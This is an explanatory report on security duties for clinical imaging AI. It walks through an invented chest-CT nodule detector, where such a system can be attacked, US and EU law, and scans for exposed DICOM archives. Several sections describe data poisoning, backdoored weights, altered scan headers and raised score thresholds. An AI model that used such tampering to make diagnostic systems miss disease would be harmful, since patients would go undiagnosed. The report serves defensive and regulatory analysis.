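# Security obligations for clinical imaging AI: patient training data, model files, software dependencies and patches

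## What does a clinical imaging AI system consist of, and where can it be attacked?

Clinical imaging AI is software that analyses medical images such as X-rays, mammograms and CT scans and passes its findings to the clinicians who read those images. Some programs measure an organ, while others mark a suspected tumour or move an urgent scan up the reading list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 692 AI algorithms by December 2023, 531 of them for radiology, according to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024). Regulators in the United States and Europe treat such software as a medical device. Its manufacturer must show that it works and protect it against data theft, tampering and known software flaws for as long as hospitals use it.

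Much of the difficulty comes from the number of separate parts, which are easier to follow in an example. The nodule detector is an invented product that searches chest CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that are mostly harmless but occasionally an early cancer. It runs on a server inside the hospital and returns marks on the images, each with a score between 0 and 1. The hospital and the numbers are also invented, but the arrangement is common. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review from September 2026, describes nodule detectors that receive scans from the scanner or the hospital archive and send back annotated images or a structured report.

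### One scan, from scanner to radiologist

A patient with a persistent cough has a chest CT. The scanner produces about 300 cross-sectional images and saves them as files in DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. Each file has a header containing the patient's name, the scanner settings and the image geometry, followed by the pixels. The scanner sends the files over the hospital network to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which the hospital uses to store and view images.

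A copy of the scan goes to a gateway, a small program that receives scans and selects which ones to pass to the detector. It reads a few header fields, keeps the series with thin slices and drops the rest. *A vendor-agnostic, PACS integrated, and DICOM-compatible software-server pipeline for testing segmentation algorithms* describes a pipeline that lets a radiologist pick the gateway from a menu in the PACS and anonymises the scan before sending it on.

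The server then converts the files into numbers. A parser reads the header, and a decompression library unpacks the pixels, which are often compressed. Both process whatever bytes they receive, so a flaw in either could let a malformed file crash the server or cause worse damage.

Preprocessing comes next. CT density has its own scale, the Hounsfield unit (HU), on which water is 0 and air is about −1000, and the software converts each stored pixel value with two numbers from the header:

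HU = slope × stored value + intercept

It then resamples the scan to an even spacing, again using the header, so the detector's input depends on the header as well as the pixels. Someone who changed the intercept would shift the density of the whole scan without changing any pixel values in the file.

When the server starts, it loads the model by copying its weights from a model file on disk into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), which does the arithmetic. The weights are the millions of numbers learned in training that determine what the model outputs. Running a scan through the model is called inference. Nodule detectors often run inference in two stages, in which one network outlines the lungs and a second detects nodules inside the outline.

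Postprocessing merges overlapping findings, discards those scoring below a threshold and converts the positions back into the scan's coordinates. The threshold may be one number in a settings file, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 would suppress most of the marks without changing the model's weights. Finally, the software writes the marks and scores into a result object, itself a DICOM file, and sends it to the PACS, where the radiologist sees the marks laid over the scan and accepts or dismisses them. The inference path is everything the scan passes through from its arrival at the AI system until the result reaches the clinician.

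A working hospital system follows the same outline, but more scans and results are lost along the way. At the University of Pennsylvania, Chatterjee and colleagues used a server in Microsoft's cloud to run a program that screens abdominal CT scans for fatty liver. Over 60 days, the hospitals' records held 3,178 scans that looked eligible. The server received 2,697 of these, rejected 1,706 on technical grounds such as slice thickness, and analysed the other 991 with an average turnaround of 2.8 minutes. The PACS and the reporting software received 784 sets of results. Network errors stopped the other 207 in batches.

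Although nobody had attacked the system, the figures suggest that an attacker could make the nodule detector miss cancers without altering the model. Tampering with the gateway's filter, or causing results to be lost on the way back, would have much the same effect. A radiologist in a hurry could mistake a missing result for a clean one unless the viewer shows the difference clearly.

### Where the weights come from

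Suppose three hospitals agree to export 40,000 old chest CTs to the manufacturer of the nodule detector. Hospital staff pull the scans from the PACS, strip the names from the headers and send the files. The manufacturer keeps them in a training store, and radiologists mark the nodules. Training software then runs the scans through the network repeatedly, adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the radiologists' marks. Once the model does well enough on scans held back for testing, the manufacturer freezes the weights, writes them to a model file and packages that file with the rest of the software as a release. After regulatory review, an engineer installs the release on the hospital's server.

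The training store is usually a better target for a thief than the server, because it holds tens of thousands of patients' scans for years. The server in Pennsylvania deleted images a week after processing them.

An attacker can also use the store to do lasting damage through data poisoning, which means changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that this needs no special privileges, because radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators add to such collections as part of their jobs. They conclude from 41 earlier security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, however large the dataset. The claim that dataset size doesn't matter rests on work with language models, so applying it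 to a CT detector is an extrapolation. Their hospital scenarios are invented, and a co-author called the most elaborate of them "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident" in an interview with Karolinska Institutet (2026).

### What needs protection, and who controls it

An attacker might target the patient data, the model weights, the incoming images or the outgoing results, or might only want to stop the service. Security specialists sort the harm into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, when someone reads information without permission; loss of integrity, when someone alters it without permission; and loss of availability, when it doesn't work when someone needs it. One kind of harm can occur without the others. For example, a thief can copy all the training data without affecting how a nodule detector works, while someone who edits the detector's scores damages integrity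 but may not expose any patient data.

No single organisation controls all the parts:

| Part | Who usually controls it | What an attacker there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, network, PACS | Hospital, with its equipment vendors | Copy or alter scans before analysis; alter or delete results |
| Gateway or AI platform | Hospital or platform vendor | Copy scans, withhold them or misdirect them |
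| Parsing, decompression and GPU libraries | Component suppliers, including open-source projects | Use a flaw to take over the server |
| Weights, thresholds, processing code | Manufacturer writes them; hospital or cloud provider hosts them | Copy the weights; change what the detector reports |
| Training store and release process | Manufacturer | Steal patient data; poison the training set; alter a release |
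| Server and operating system | Hospital or cloud provider | Stop the service; reach everything else on the machine |

The platform is easy to overlook. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, hospital trusts send images to a shared platform, which forwards them to a suitable AI product and receives the results. The platform operator therefore handles both the scans and the results. A platform can also run on the hospital's own premises. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a server at the University of California, San Francisco that ran its models on a platform from the chip maker NVIDIA and showed the results in a separate web application, outside the clinical record.

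This division makes responsibility hard to assign. The manufacturer is accountable to the regulator for the security of the nodule detector, which would probably count as a "cyber device" (a category for connected devices) under US law, but it has no authority over the hospital's PACS. The hospital generally cannot rewrite the software on the server it runs.

Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, treat every component connected to a medical AI device as a point where an attacker could feed it false data. They built a tool that maps a device's components, looks up their known vulnerabilities and drafts attack scenarios, and they tried it on the documents of five FDA-cleared devices. The tool was always right about which technologies a document named. Only 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were correct, so a person still has to check the list and remove the wrong ones. The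 study reviewed designs on paper and did not involve breaking into any device.

Installing the nodule detector puts its weights on a machine that the manufacturer does not own. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on attacks and defences for models that run locally, mostly on phones and other small devices. About half of the defences dealt with theft of the model as intellectual property. None dealt with inputs altered to mislead the model, although roughly a third of the research on attacks concerned such inputs. If the same is true for hospital servers, researchers have done more to protect manufacturers from theft than to protect patients from wrong results caused by altered inputs.

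A computer can detect changes to a model file by calculating its digest, a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function derives from the file, and comparing it with the original digest. Changing even one bit of a 400-megabyte file produces a different digest. But if the original digest is stored beside the file, an intruder can replace both. To make such a replacement detectable, the manufacturer can sign the file with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who approved the file and whether it has changed since. A poisoned model still passes this check if the manufacturer signed it in good faith, because a signature does not verify the model's quality.

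Each known vulnerability in ordinary software gets a public number, called a CVE identifier, so that a hospital, a manufacturer and a supplier can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

### What attackers have done to hospitals

Most of the attacks on record are ransomware and data theft. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In February 2026 an attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center closed all 35 of its clinics (Lyngaas, 2026, *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*). Staff cancelled elective procedures and switched to pen and paper. The hospital had shut down all its IT systems as a precaution, so a nodule detector there would have been unavailable even if no attacker had touched it.

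Theft is less noticeable, and patients may learn of it late. Vital Imaging, a Miami chain of imaging centres, noticed an intrusion in February 2025 and issued its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) fourteen months later, in April 2026. The intruders removed files containing diagnostic results and Social Security numbers. Many attackers both steal data and extort their victims. For example, the ransomware gang Rhysida claimed a July 2025 attack on a Tennessee hospital that exposed the data of 337,917 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026). Some hospitals have left image archives open to the internet, where outsiders can get the images without breaking in.

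Attack counts vary by source. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites at least 289 incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024 and an FBI figure of 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare organisations in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports 134 confirmed attacks on US providers in 2025, as counted by the research firm Comparitech. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments. He also said that such attacks have grown exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to verify without published data.

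*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, August 2026) is the widest survey of attackers' methods. It combines three public sources: ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour; a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used; and the US national vulnerability database. It identifies 44 "entities" with documented healthcare targets (25 groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns) and gathers every technique that ATT&CK lists for them. The resulting 1,214 records cover 333 techniques and date from 2017 to 2024.

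Techniques for avoiding detection are the largest category in every year, at 15 to 20% of the records. (The paper's discussion puts the share above 25%, which does not match its results.) Twelve of the 44 entities log in with valid accounts, which makes the intruder look like a member of staff. This is probably the most useful finding for the nodule detector, since the gateway and the server both rely on such accounts.

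The method limits what can be concluded from the other findings. ATT&CK lists what a group has done against any target, so a given record may come from an attack on a bank or a ministry. The dates are those on which MITRE created its entries, and the attacks may be older. Rahi and colleagues report that techniques for first getting into a network fell from 9% of records to zero. Attackers still have to get in, so the drop must largely reflect gaps in documentation, which Rahi and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent, such as the number of entities that use the Windows command shell, which is 11 in the text and 17 in a table.

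The paper reports no incidents involving clinical AI, but it maps ATT&CK techniques to ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE itself links 33 of the techniques to ATLAS. Rahi and colleagues matched the rest by general purpose, and they acknowledge that those matches are weaker. They infer that the groups already attacking hospitals could reach diagnostic models by the same means. That seems right about access, because a stolen password works on an AI server as well as on any other. But those groups may not want to alter a model, because a gang that lives on ransom payments has little obvious reason to make one miss a nodule.

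### Tampering with scans and models

Evidence for tampering comes from experiments. UPMC's *Cancer-Spotting AI and Human Experts Can Be Fooled by Image-Tampering Attacks* (2021) describes a simulated attack in which University of Pittsburgh researchers falsified mammograms and fooled both an AI model and radiologists. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports a March 2026 study in which only 41% of radiologists who did not know its purpose spotted AI-generated X-rays unprompted. The researchers controlled the images in both studies, and neither tested whether an outsider could get a false image into a working PACS. Other researchers have altered model weights, also in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, for AI systems in general, the feasibility of tampering in practice "has not been established".

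Web and news searches in October 2026 found no confirmed case of tampering with a clinical AI model in use or with its input images. This is limited reassurance, because a nodule missed through tampering looks just like one missed through ordinary error. Someone who alters a diagnosis also has every reason to keep quiet, unlike a ransomware gang, which has to reveal itself to get paid.

The searches found one claimed attack. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), published on an anonymous website, says that somebody altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays between the PACS and an AI screening program at a hospital trust in the East of England over about six weeks. The page labels the incident "confirmed" but names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no trust, regulator or news organisation appears to have corroborated it. The account is also somewhat inconsistent. The alterations supposedly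 pushed the model towards confident negative results, yet the vendor reportedly noticed them because the scores had drifted towards the middle of the range. Without a named hospital or a regulator's statement, the incident does not count as a known case.

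## Which laws and guidance set the security duties?

In the United States, most of a manufacturer's security duties depend on whether its software is legally a medical device. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of medical software from that category, including programs that only store, transfer or display data and some clinical decision support programs, which advise clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support programs are exempt.

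An advisory program must pass four tests to avoid regulation as a device. Its maker must not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals from laboratory tests and sensors. It must also work with ordinary medical information, support a clinician's decision, and let the clinician check the basis for its advice. A nodule detector analyses medical images, so it fails the first test and is regulated as a device regardless of the other three.

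Under the first test, even measuring or enhancing an image counts as analysis, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). In one of its examples, a program turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. If the program also analyses the image to produce those findings, the FDA regulates it.

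The January 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's approach to some advisory programs, mainly those that offer a single recommendation. It left the first test largely unchanged from 2022, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington also sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. The test is part of the statute, so the FDA could not have dropped it.

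The gateway that forwards scans to the detector is harder to classify, because it may be exempt if another company sells it as a separate product that only transfers data. No device manufacturer would then be responsible for the gateway, so the detector's manufacturer would have to plan for the possibility that someone has compromised it.

### Section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to anyone who asks the FDA for permission to market a "cyber device", normally the manufacturer. Most imaging AI gets that permission through a 510(k), a submission in which the applicant argues that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Section 524B covers 510(k)s as well as the routes for novel and high-risk devices.

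The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that includes software the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The FDA reads the second condition broadly. A device counts if it could connect to the internet by any means, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to, and a USB port or Bluetooth radio is enough. The nodule detector therefore meets all three conditions, even if the hospital's firewall keeps its server off the internet. This broad reading is the FDA's interpretation rather than the statute's wording, but a company selling networked imaging software would gain little by disputing it. The FDA may exempt types of devices by publishing a list of them.

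The manufacturer of a cyber device has four duties:

1. Submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities that emerge after the device is on the market, "in a reasonable time". The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure for receiving reports of flaws from outsiders and telling users about them.
2. Design, develop and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and "related systems" are secure, and make updates and patches available.
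3. Give the FDA an SBOM (software bill of materials), a list of the product's software components that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf ones.
4. Comply with any further requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

The second duty requires patches on two schedules. The manufacturer must fix "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle that it can justify. It must fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. The FDA considers a risk uncontrolled when the remaining risk of patient harm is unacceptable. A patch may also need the FDA's permission, depending on what it changes.

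The law doesn't set a number of days for either patching schedule. The FDA expects the regular cycle to reflect the level of risk, and gives a networked thermometer and a surgical robot as contrasting examples. It also warns that attackers can use a seemingly low-risk device to reach others on the same network. That is a reasonable concern for an imaging AI server that exchanges files with the PACS all day.

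The law does not define "related systems". The FDA includes the manufacturer's update servers and the device's connections to hospital networks, but considers them only as far as they affect the device's security. On that reading, the training store probably falls outside section 524B if it has no connection to the installed detector. Thieves could then steal 40,000 patients' scans from the store without the manufacturer breaching the section, though privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe may still apply.

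Older products are another gap. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* confirms that section 524B does not apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023. The manufacturer of a nodule detector cleared in 2021, for example, must comply with the section only if it changes the product enough to need a new submission. However, Congress preserved the FDA's general power to ensure that older devices are safe, which can include their cybersecurity.

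The U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title lists failure to comply with the second duty as a prohibited act, which can lead to court injunctions and criminal prosecution. That entry does not mention the other three duties. A manufacturer that left out its vulnerability plan or its SBOM would be more likely to face problems during the FDA's review, before it could sell the device.

The FDA gives an example of how a 510(k) could fail on security. A company submits nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more data and, if the answer is inadequate, would probably find the product not equivalent to the older product it is compared with. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, therefore warns manufacturers that copying an older product's security may not be enough.

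### What the FDA recommends

FDA guidance explains how to meet these duties, but it is not law. The FDA issued its first premarket cybersecurity guidance in 2014 and replaced it in 2023. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) announced the next version, which added a section on cyber devices. The current version, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dates from 3 February 2026 and aligns the text with a new quality-system regulation that took effect the day before.

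"Should" in this guidance means that the FDA recommends something but does not require it. A manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law, but doing so could be slow and expensive because section 524B lets the FDA require the information it needs to judge whether a cyber device meets the four duties.

The quality-system regulation is binding. It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for making medical devices, and requires manufacturers to document how they manage risk and to validate their software. The FDA says this work may need to cover cybersecurity.

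The guidance sets five security objectives, and it says that they can apply to devices containing AI. Two are confidentiality and availability. The other three are:

- **Authenticity, including integrity.** The nodule detector can verify where a scan or an update came from, as well as that nobody has altered it.
- **Authorization.** Users and programs can do only what they have permission to do.

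- **Secure and timely updatability and patchability.** The manufacturer can fix the software quickly without giving an attacker a way in.

The amount of evidence should grow with the risk. A thermometer with no connections needs little evidence, but the same thermometer needs much more if a machine uses its readings to control a treatment.

The main document in a submission is a cybersecurity risk management report. It should include a threat model, which describes how someone could attack the system and what would prevent it, and an assessment of the resulting risks. The manufacturer adds the software bill of materials (SBOM), an assessment of known vulnerabilities in the components, and an explanation of any defects it has left unfixed. The report should also match each risk to the control and test that address it.

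The FDA also asks for "architecture views", which are diagrams with explanations. One shows the whole system, another shows how updates reach the device, and a third shows how an attack could harm several patients. The third matters a great deal for imaging AI because an attacker who replaces the detector's model file affects everyone scanned until the hospital notices.

The submission should also contain test results, with the original reports from any outside testers and the manufacturer's reasons for postponing any fix. The FDA recommends repeating security tests after release at intervals that suit the risk, for example every year. A management plan should set out who watches for new vulnerabilities, which sources they check and how long a patch will take to reach hospitals. The labelling should include the network ports the device needs, instructions for configuring it securely and the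 date when support will end.

For imaging AI, the guidance is weak on later changes. When a change requires a new submission but is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, the FDA accepts a shorter set of documents. Its examples include "a change to an algorithm" that leaves the software's architecture, structure and connectivity alone. Retraining the nodule detector on new scans could fit that description, but it could also introduce poisoned data, and the new weights could behave differently even if every connection and library stayed the same. The FDA says only that such changes "could" qualify, so a reviewer may still ask for more documents.

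### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

A separate document deals with attacks on the model itself. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft from 7 January 2025 that covers the whole life of an AI device and includes a section on cybersecurity. It gives seven examples of risks that an attacker could cause or worsen:

| Risk | What the draft says an attacker could do |
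|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Insert false or maliciously altered data, for example to affect a diagnosis |
| Model inversion or stealing | Infer details from a model or copy it |
| Model evasion | Craft or alter an input so that the model misclassifies it |
| Data leakage | Get at sensitive data used in training or inference |
| Overfitting | Deliberately "overfit" the model so that it copes badly with altered patient data |
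| Model bias | Introduce or increase bias by manipulating training data, or plant a backdoor that triggers it |
| Performance drift | Shift the input data so that the model becomes less accurate |

Poisoning, evasion, theft and leakage are attacks or direct results of attacks. Overfitting is an ordinary training fault, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The draft doesn't explain how an outsider would cause it. An outsider would need to interfere with the training data or the training process, which the manufacturer would have to defend regardless of the result. Overfitting is relevant to security because it can make it easier to work out whose data a model learned from, but the draft doesn't mention this.

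Similarly, a detector's accuracy can drift because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, and the draft covers such changes in its section on performance monitoring. An attacker could imitate these changes by altering scans a little at a time. It is reasonable to mention drift because monitoring might catch both, but a manufacturer that lists drift as a threat still has to work out who could alter the scans, and where.

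The list's seven entries also leave out attacks in which someone replaces or edits the weights on the hospital's server, or hides hostile code in a model file. The list mentions backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains the attacker's trigger, only under bias. But a backdoor that makes the detector ignore nodules would be dangerous even if it affected every group of patients equally. The FDA says the list is not exhaustive, and its general guidance covers the authenticity of software, so these omissions don't excuse a manufacturer from considering such attacks.

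The draft calls for manufacturers to explain how their testing addresses the model's risks, and to include at least malformed-input testing and penetration testing. Malformed-input testing, or fuzzing, feeds damaged or unexpected files to the software to see whether it fails safely, and it suits the DICOM parser and the decompression library. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the system.

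Fuzzing and penetration testing are both useful, but a device could pass them with a compromised model inside. A scan subtly altered to hide a nodule is still a valid DICOM file, so fuzzing might never produce anything like it. Penetration testers may take over the server without examining how the model behaves. If the final guidance is to address evasion and poisoning, it probably also needs to name tests for them.

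Some of the suggested controls fit the risks well. Against poisoning, the draft recommends validating and authenticating data and using cryptographic hashes to detect changes. Against evasion, it recommends strict input checks and adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately misleading examples so that it learns to resist them. It warns that this training can reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they handled the trade-off. Against leakage, it recommends access controls, encryption and removing patients' identities.

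Other controls are harder to match to a risk. For forged data that causes overfitting or bias, the draft suggests:

- Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. This could blunt the effect of a few forged records, but its main use is to stop a model from revealing patient data, and the draft does not list it for that.
- Secure multi-party computation, which lets hospitals train a model together without showing each other their data. It protects confidentiality, but it could make forged data harder to spot because nobody can inspect the full collection.
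- Watermarking, which hides a mark in a model to prove who owns it. It may help a manufacturer pursue a thief, but it does nothing about bias.

The draft is not yet final, and even the final version will be a recommendation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that the FDA had made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA is taking comments on its priorities until 30 November. The draft refers manufacturers to the 2023 premarket guidance, which the FDA has since replaced twice, so at least those references need updating.

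### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 sets its basic security duties. Under Annex I, section 17.2, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account risk management, "including information security". Section 17.4 requires them to set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures needed to run the software as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. The manufacturer of the nodule detector must therefore tell the hospital what kind of network the product needs.

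These requirements are binding but very general. For example, they do not mention an SBOM or a patch cycle. MDCG 2019-16, non-binding guidance from a group of national device authorities, gives more detail. It advises manufacturers to design security in from the start, consider how security risks affect patient safety and keep watching for vulnerabilities after sale. It predates the EU's AI Act by more than four years.

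The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the model. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body under the device rules. Software that informs diagnosis generally needs this assessment, so the nodule detector would be high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. The provider must also, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

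Article 15 includes much of what is in the FDA's draft but doesn't list overfitting or drift among the attacks. Unlike the draft, it is law, though its phrase "where appropriate" still leaves the manufacturer and its assessor to decide how much protection is enough.

Manufacturers have until 2 August 2028 to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products. The duties were due to apply a year earlier, but a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also sets a date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as recruitment.

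Article 15 of the AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules and moving them to a different part of the Act's annex. The high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only through later measures under device law. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so a manufacturer planning for 2028 can't safely assume that Article 15 won't apply.

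The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets security requirements for products with digital elements, but it excludes products that the MDR covers, including the nodule detector. It could cover a general-purpose image router that isn't itself a medical device, which would give the gateway security duties in Europe that it might lack in the United States.

### The Illumina settlement

The best-known enforcement case over the security of a medical product relied on the False Claims Act rather than section 524B. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle the case. The Act penalises companies that make false claims for government money, and it lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. A former Illumina employee brought this case.

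The government alleged that Illumina sold federal agencies sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2023. It also alleged that the company lacked an adequate product security programme and falsely claimed that its software met recognised cybersecurity standards. The settlement resolved these allegations without a finding of liability. The government's case did not depend on showing that anyone had broken into a machine.

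An imaging AI company could face the same kind of claim if it sold to a veterans' hospital and overstated its security. Morgan Lewis points to that risk in manufacturers' statements to the government about meeting cybersecurity requirements. But the case gives little indication of how courts would read section 524B, which was in force for only the last six months of the period. The sum was also small for a company with annual revenue of about $4 billion.

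Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer:

| Duty | Source | Binding? | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities | Section 524B(b)(1) | Yes, for submissions since 29 March 2023 | Whoever submits the device to the FDA, normally the manufacturer |
| Keep the device and related systems secure; provide patches | Section 524B(b)(2) | Yes; failure is a prohibited act | Same |
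| Supply an SBOM to the FDA | Section 524B(b)(3) | Yes | Same |
| Manage risk and validate software | US quality-system regulation | Yes | Manufacturer |
| Meet five security objectives; document threats, design and tests | FDA premarket guidance, February 2026 | No | Recommended to manufacturers |
| Address risks specific to AI; run fuzz and penetration tests | FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | No, and not final | Recommended to manufacturers |
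| Make no false security claims to obtain federal money | False Claims Act | Yes | Any company selling to the US government |
| Build information security into development; state minimum IT security measures | MDR, Annex I, 17.2 and 17.4 | Yes | Manufacturer |
| Follow detailed advice on meeting the MDR's security requirements | MDCG 2019-16 | No | Recommended to manufacturers |
| Protect high-risk AI against poisoning, evasion and similar attacks | AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for devices from 2 August 2028 unless the law changes | Provider, normally the manufacturer |

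## How is patient training data stolen from storage, and what protects it?

Section 524B probably doesn't cover a training store that has no connection to the installed device, so the safety of the scans in it depends mostly on privacy law and on whoever holds the copies, of which there are usually several. The nodule detector's 40,000 chest CTs contain about 12 million images. At half a megabyte each, they take up roughly 6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

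### The copies a training set leaves behind

Each hospital exports its scans to a folder before stripping out the names, and the named originals stay there until someone deletes them. The hospital then sends the cleaned files to the manufacturer, sometimes through a transfer server that keeps its own copy. The manufacturer stores them in a cloud bucket, a storage area that programs reach over the internet with an access key.

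After that, people and software make more copies. An annotation company downloads the scans so its radiologists can mark the nodules. An engineer copies a few thousand to a workstation to test an idea and forgets about them. Backup software copies the bucket every night and may keep the old versions for years after someone deletes the originals.

The bucket is the most valuable target, but it is probably not the easiest to steal from, because the manufacturer knows it is there and pays people to look after it. The forgotten export folder, the workstation and the annotation company's server are probably less well protected. A theft from the export folder would do the most harm, since its scans still carry names. This ranking is a judgement, because the surveys of exposed systems count servers and don't trace copies of training data.

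Most thefts of stored patient data require no special technique. If a server doesn't authenticate users, anyone who can reach it can download its images. A thief with a stolen password or access key can open a cloud storage bucket from anywhere until someone revokes that credential. An intruder already inside a company's network can copy files out.

### How many archives are open to the internet?

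In October 2026 the security company Forescout reported that more than 5,500 medical information systems were exposed to the internet. About 2,200 of them (40%) were PACS and 46% were electronic record systems, according to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks*. Forescout also analysed 2.5 million devices inside more than 50 healthcare networks. It is unclear whether the exposed systems were found in those networks or across the internet as a whole, because *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, 2026) ties them to that dataset, while Help Net Security reports the two separately.

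Four years earlier, Forescout's *Internet Exposure of Medical Devices and Systems* (2022) used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to count 7,168 exposed systems, almost half of them PACS. The 2026 number may be lower because hospitals have improved, or only because Forescout counted differently.

The methods behind scans for DICOM servers are better documented. In the most careful scan, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026) searched all of IPv4, the internet's main address system, three times in January 2026. They asked each server they found only to accept a connection and confirm it was responding, and never requested patient data. Removing honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers set up to watch attackers, and other false responses cut the count by 39%, to 3,979 servers. All of these accepted unencrypted connections from strangers,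 and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

Yaben and colleagues never requested images from the servers, so they cannot tell how many hold real patients' scans. They note that a server that accepts a stranger's connection typically also accepts every other command, including requests to search and download.

Two other teams scanned at about the same time. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) included part of the newer IPv6 address system and counted only services with an authentication flaw. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* (Huq and Alves) relied on Shodan's records instead of contacting the servers.

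| Scan | Method | DICOM servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Forescout, September 2022 | Shodan search | 4,114, including 825 honeypots |
| Yazdanmehr, 2023 | Six months of scanning; undisclosed filtering | 3,806 |
| Brüggemann and colleagues, October 2025 | One scan, IPv4 and part of IPv6 | 1,780 with authentication flaws |
| Huq and Alves, November–December 2025 | Shodan search with some filtering | 3,627 |
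| Yaben and colleagues, January 2026 | Three passes over IPv4; published filtering | 3,979 |

The totals of open servers depend too much on each scan's method to show a trend. In the United Kingdom, Huq and Alves counted 75, while Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) found just over 30. But every scan found well over a thousand open servers in total, and owners are slow to close them. About half of the servers that Yaben and colleagues followed showed no sign of maintenance in five months, and warning the owners produced only a modest, short-lived improvement.

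The DICOM standard is partly to blame for this exposure. *Web-Based DICOM Viewers* explains that the standard defines how to encrypt a connection but doesn't require encryption. Logging in is also optional, because the standard's designers assumed a closed hospital network. *Information Hiding in the DICOM Message Service and Upper Layer Service* also attributes much of the exposure to open-source and cheap PACS software in small practices. An annotation company or research group that needs to view scans may well install the same programs.

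Strangers look for these servers. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a honeypot for nine months and received 3,425 DICOM requests from 1,283 addresses. About 12% were searches for records, and nearly all the rest only checked whether the server was online. Some of the traffic came from commercial scanning services, so these figures overstate the number of would-be thieves.

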